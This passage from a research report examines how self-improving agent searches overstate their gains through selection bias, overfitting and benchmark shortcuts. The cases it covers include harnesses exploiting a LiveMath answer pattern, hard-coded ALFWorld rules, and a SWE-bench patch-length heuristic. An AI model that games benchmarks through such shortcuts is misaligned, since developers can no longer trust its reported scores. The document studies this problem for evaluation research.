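|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 | −1.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 18.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 |
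| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

With 16 questions, the overstatement was as high as 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2. It arises when someone takes the optimiser's validation score as the result. The gains in the original GEPA paper come from separate test sets, so these figures don't apply to them.

GEPA's held-out gains were no better with 256 validation questions than with 16. Each version used 2,250 evaluations, which was enough to build a pool of 91 instructions with the small set but only nine with the large one. Choosing from many roughly measured candidates worked about as well as choosing from a few that were measured more accurately. A team could therefore reasonably search with 16 questions, as long as it doesn't publish the score on them. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions in both cases, so the larger set improved measurement without shrinking the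 pool, and it doubled MIPROv2's held-out gain on TREC.

The gap matters most when there is little left to improve. When GEPA with 16 questions started from one of its own best instructions, its selection score rose by 25 points on both tasks, but held-out accuracy rose by only 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. Hu and Tang found the same pattern in their simpler loop when Qwen3.5-4B tried to improve a competent instruction. Over eight runs, the selection score rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by 0.2 on Banking77. They added four of the eight runs after seeing the first four.

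### A check on 64 fresh questions

Hu and Tang's remedy is to keep 64 questions out of the loop and use them to score only the starting instruction and the current one. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the budget of a loop with 16 selection questions. They compared it with two estimates that need no extra evaluations, using 151 runs with 16 selection questions:

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
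|---|---|---|---|
| Selection score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection score, corrected using the loop's own records | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The correction in the second row shrinks each winner's lead according to how much the candidates' scores vary by chance. It works on average but is off by as much as 8.5 points for individual combinations of model and task, because it can't detect errors that all the candidates share.

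The fresh questions remove the bias, but a single estimate is still off by about 6 points, and the average true gain in these runs was only 6.2. One check on 64 questions often can't show whether a loop improved its agent. Hu and Tang estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. Unbiased errors do mostly cancel when results are averaged, however. If 20 teams each published a gain measured on 64 fresh questions, the average would be close to the truth, whereas the average of 20 selection scores like these would still be 11 points too high.

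SIREN deals with the same reporting problem more formally. According to Hu and Tang, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu et al., 2026) studies searches over prompts or programs that reuse benchmark questions within a fixed budget. It measures how optimistic the resulting scores are and uses held-out splits to draw statistical conclusions about the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying. SIREN assumes a fixed shortlist of candidates and a stabilised way of selecting among them, which suits a developer choosing between a handful of finished prompts. A search like the Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to fit into it because each new version depends on the scores of earlier ones.

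Fresh tasks are more urgent because most published searches don't already use them. Arce (2026) audited 41 papers and stated the main result in the title, *Most self-improving LLM-agent papers fail two or more evaluation traps*. According to Hu and Tang, the audit shows that the papers commonly omit controls needed for valid conclusions. A count of failures can't be used to measure how much any paper overstates its gain. Readers can't check a result when a control is missing, but the result may still be right.

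### Searching for an evaluation method

Selection can also distort a score when researchers are searching for a way to evaluate agents rather than for an agent. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted a cheaper way to test agents that operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. Without changing the agents, they compared methods of choosing small subsets of tasks from existing benchmarks, looking for subsets that would give nearly the same scores and rankings as the full benchmarks.

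To test a method, they left out each agent in turn, chose tasks using the other agents' results, and compared the left-out agent's score on those tasks with its score on the full benchmark. After several rounds of these tests, they chose a method that picks tasks on which agents show the same mix of successes and failures as on the full benchmark. They then used the smallest subset that kept the rank correlation at 0.95 or above. For OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, this was 50 of 295 tasks.

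Each test leaves one agent out when choosing tasks, but that agent's error still helps decide between methods. If researchers try dozens of methods and keep the one with the smallest error, that error is a selection score and will tend to be lower than the method's error on new agents. An unbiased estimate requires agents that were not used in any of the comparisons, such as models released afterwards.

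### Validation and test scores for agent harnesses

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied searches that rewrite an agent's whole harness rather than instructions of a hundred words. Most of their experiments use Meta-Harness, the search that VERSE also built on. In Meta-Harness, a coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses and writes new ones. They ran Meta-Harness in 16 settings, each pairing a benchmark with a base model, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer.

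The proposer could inspect everything that happened on the search tasks but saw only an overall score for the validation tasks. At the end, Ding and colleagues kept two harnesses, the one with the best search score and the one with the best validation score, and ran both on test tasks. In the table, the search gains are averages over the settings for each benchmark, calculated from the published figures:

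| Benchmark | Search, validation and test tasks | Settings | Average gain on search tasks | Change in test score from choosing by validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in a text game) | 50, 36, 120 | 5 | 72.4 points | +8.0 points |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research maths) | 35, 18, 124 | 5 | 43.4 points | +0.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 48, 24, 50 | 4 | 20.3 points | +8.5 points |
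| CREATE (finding varied associations) | 120, 80, 561 | 2 | 22.7 on its own scale | −0.4 on its own scale |

Choosing by validation score raised the test score in 10 of the 16 settings and lowered it in six. Three of the benchmarks have only 18 to 36 validation tasks, which gives a validation score a standard error of up to about 12 points, so some bad choices were inevitable. In 14 settings, the harness chosen by validation gained less on the test tasks than the best gain on the search tasks. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that validation doesn't reliably prevent overfitting. But choosing by validation can only pick from the harnesses the search produced, so it can't raise a test score to match a search score that selection has inflated.

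They also ran two other searches, SkillOpt and AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering), for a total of 25 settings. Fifteen remain after excluding ALFWorld and the settings with no clear gain on the search tasks. The test gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 of these, less than half as large in eight, and negative in four.

### Test gains with other explanations

A gain on test tasks can also have causes other than a better agent. To separate them, Ding and colleagues build two more versions of the agent. One is the starting harness with as much computation as the final harness uses, for example by running it several times and taking a majority vote. The other is the final harness with any shortcuts removed. If $S$ is the score on the search tasks, the gain splits into three parts:

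$$\begin{aligned} T &= S(\text{start, more compute}) - S(\text{start}) \\ O &= S(\text{final}) - S(\text{final, no shortcuts}) \\ G &= S(\text{final, no shortcuts}) - S(\text{start, more compute}) \end{aligned}$$

$T$ is the part that extra computation could have produced without a search, $O$ is the part due to shortcuts, and $G$ is the rest. An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and a person reviews its findings. Since they may miss some shortcuts, $O$ is a lower bound on the part due to shortcuts and $G$ is an upper bound on the general improvement.

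LiveMath has a flaw that affects every split of the data. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option says that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven, and the option saying this is always the right answer. Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and AHE all produced harnesses that use this pattern, as code, written advice or part of the prompt. The same kind of option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is always right, so the shortcut works there too. With the smallest base model, the final Meta-Harness agent answered all 53 of those questions correctly but only 22 of the other 71. Without this breakdown, its test score would look like evidence of better mathematics.

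On ALFWorld, the explanation is probably the proposer's prior knowledge. For the smallest base model, the search turned a 66-line harness into a 503-line one that never calls the base model. The new harness consists of fixed rules, such as looking for tomatoes in the fridge or on the countertop and using the microwave for anything that needs heating. It solved every search game and 93.3% of the test games, even though Ding and colleagues had kept some types of chore and one room out of the search. The search games can't have supplied all of these rules, so Ding and colleagues suggest that the proposer was already familiar with the benchmark.

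They count 98% of the ALFWorld gain from Meta-Harness as overfitting. In this report's terms, very little of it is selection leakage, because the gain carries over to games that the search never used. The rules work well in ALFWorld, but they would not help an agent in a different environment or even with differently worded instructions.

CREATE rewards long and varied lists of answers, so calling the model more often helps. The final harness for Claude Haiku 4.5 makes 20 calls per question. Giving the starting harness a matching amount of computation reproduced 49% of the gain. With Qwen3.6-35B, the starting harness with matched computation did better than the final harness. Gains from extra calls are real and will carry over to new tasks, but a user could have had them without a search by paying for more calls.

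In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026), Meta-Harness raised the single-attempt score of GPT-OSS-20B by 25.1 points on LawBench, where the agent predicts criminal charges. The gain shrank to 3 points when both harnesses had 64 attempts at each task and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The search had mostly made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time. This helps anyone who needs the right answer on the first attempt, but it is a more modest achievement than solving new kinds of task.

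Ding and colleagues attribute an average of 54% of the gain to shortcuts and 14% to extra computation across the 21 settings with a clear gain. These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since nearly all the shortcuts come from ALFWorld and LiveMath. In the five SWE-bench settings with a clear gain, shortcuts account for an average of only about 5% of it. The one shortcut they found there warns the agent whenever a patch adds 12 lines or more, because the correct fixes in the benchmark are usually short. It resembles the general-looking edits of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

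A gain that involves no shortcuts can still be due to luck. In three of the SWE-bench settings, Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts and no effect of extra computation, so the method assigns 100% of the gain to $G$. In two of the three, both with Meta-Harness, the final harness then did worse than the starting harness on the test tasks. The search gains in those two had been four and six tasks out of 48, which luck could easily produce in a search that tries many harnesses. Reviewing the code wouldn't reveal this. The significance test that Ding and colleagues apply first doesn't account for it either, because it compares the winner with the starting harness as if they had tried only one alternative.

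### New tasks after the search

In practice, developers improve an agent, meet new tasks and improve it again. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, imitated this cycle with hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Each search first had 200 runs to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 tasks. The team tested the resulting agents on those 12 tasks and 10 new ones. Each search then had another 200 runs to improve its agent on all 22 tasks.

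They compared GEPA, Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL, a method from their own company that rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Every agent tried each task twice. The scores on the 10 new tasks are calculated by subtraction, and the figure for RELAI-VCL matches the one that the team published:

| Agent | 12 tasks, after the first search | 10 new tasks, after the first search | All 22 tasks, after the second search |
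|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% (no search) |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 77.3% |

GEPA gained 8 points on the tasks it searched on and lost 15 on the new ones, an overstatement of 23 points. But the gain is two runs out of 24 and the loss is three out of 20, so the scores alone are weak evidence. The prompt is more convincing evidence, because it grew from 5 lines to 103 during the first search and much of the added text consists of lessons from particular tasks. After the second search, GEPA scored 72.7% on all 22 tasks, but it had used all of them in its searches by then, so this score is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a third batch.

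The comparison between methods is even less certain. Meta-Harness did better than RELAI-VCL on the new tasks by one run out of 20, although one table caption lists RELAI-VCL as having "the only positive transfer to unseen tasks". The new tasks are also the hard tasks with a 30-minute time limit, not a random sample, while the first 12 have a 15-minute limit. An edit that suits short tasks could therefore fail on the new ones for reasons unrelated to overfitting.

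### From short instructions to large coding agents

Hu and Tang acknowledge that their results come from short instructions and small models (the largest proposer had 27 billion parameters) and that they tested no agents or coding tasks. It isn't obvious whether the overstatement would be larger or smaller in a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Some differences from Hu and Tang's experiments suggest that the coding searches overstate their scores by less. The coding searches select on 50 to 500 tasks, while Hu and Tang's worst figures come from loops with 16 questions. Their loops with 64 questions inflated scores by 5 to 12 points, a range that includes the 9 points estimated for the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50 Polyglot tasks. A frontier model may also write better proposals, which would leave less room for luck, but within the range Hu and Tang tested, stronger proposers made little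 difference to how often a rewrite did harm.

Other differences point the other way. When Hu and Tang's models answer questions, they always choose the most likely next word, so rerunning the same instruction would give almost the same score. (The models do sample at random when they write new instructions.) Coding agents usually sample their output, which adds another source of luck to their scores. A harness can also hold much more of what was learned about particular tasks than an instruction of at most 180 words can, as the 503-line program for ALFWorld shows.

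Experiments by Zhou, Peng and colleagues, which are closer to current practice, show that overstated gains are not confined to small models. They ran three optimisers that rewrite an agent's "skill", a written procedure that it reads before each task. The agents used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or GPT-6-Luna for command-line tasks, customer service and business workflows, and each optimiser selected skills using at most 30 tasks. Over 16 learned skills, test success was on average 0.1 points higher than with the hand-written skill the optimisers started from, with individual results ranging from 11.1 points worse to 6.4 better. When the team replayed the selection with unchanged copies of the starting skill, the selection gains were about as large as in the real runs. The learned skills also made the agents more expensive to run, because they read about 16% more input text.

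These optimisers started from a good hand-written skill. When two of them started from three words instead, test success with GPT-6-Luna on the business workflows rose by 18.3 and 19.4 points, matching the runs that started from the hand-written skill. Similarly, in Hu and Tang's loops, starting from a one-sentence instruction left room for large real gains on TREC, while starting from a competent instruction left almost none. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent was deliberately simple, so a large real gain is quite plausible. If the same search started from a well-built coding agent, the real gain should be much smaller, and luck and overfitting would make up a larger share of the published gain.

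A direct test would repeat Hu and Tang's comparison using a large coding agent. Their experiments took about 28 hours of rented computing time, plus some runs on an ordinary graphics card. Repeating one row of their first table would take 16 runs, eight for each of two selection-set sizes. At $22,000 for each Darwin Gödel Machine search on SWE-bench, that row would cost about $350,000.
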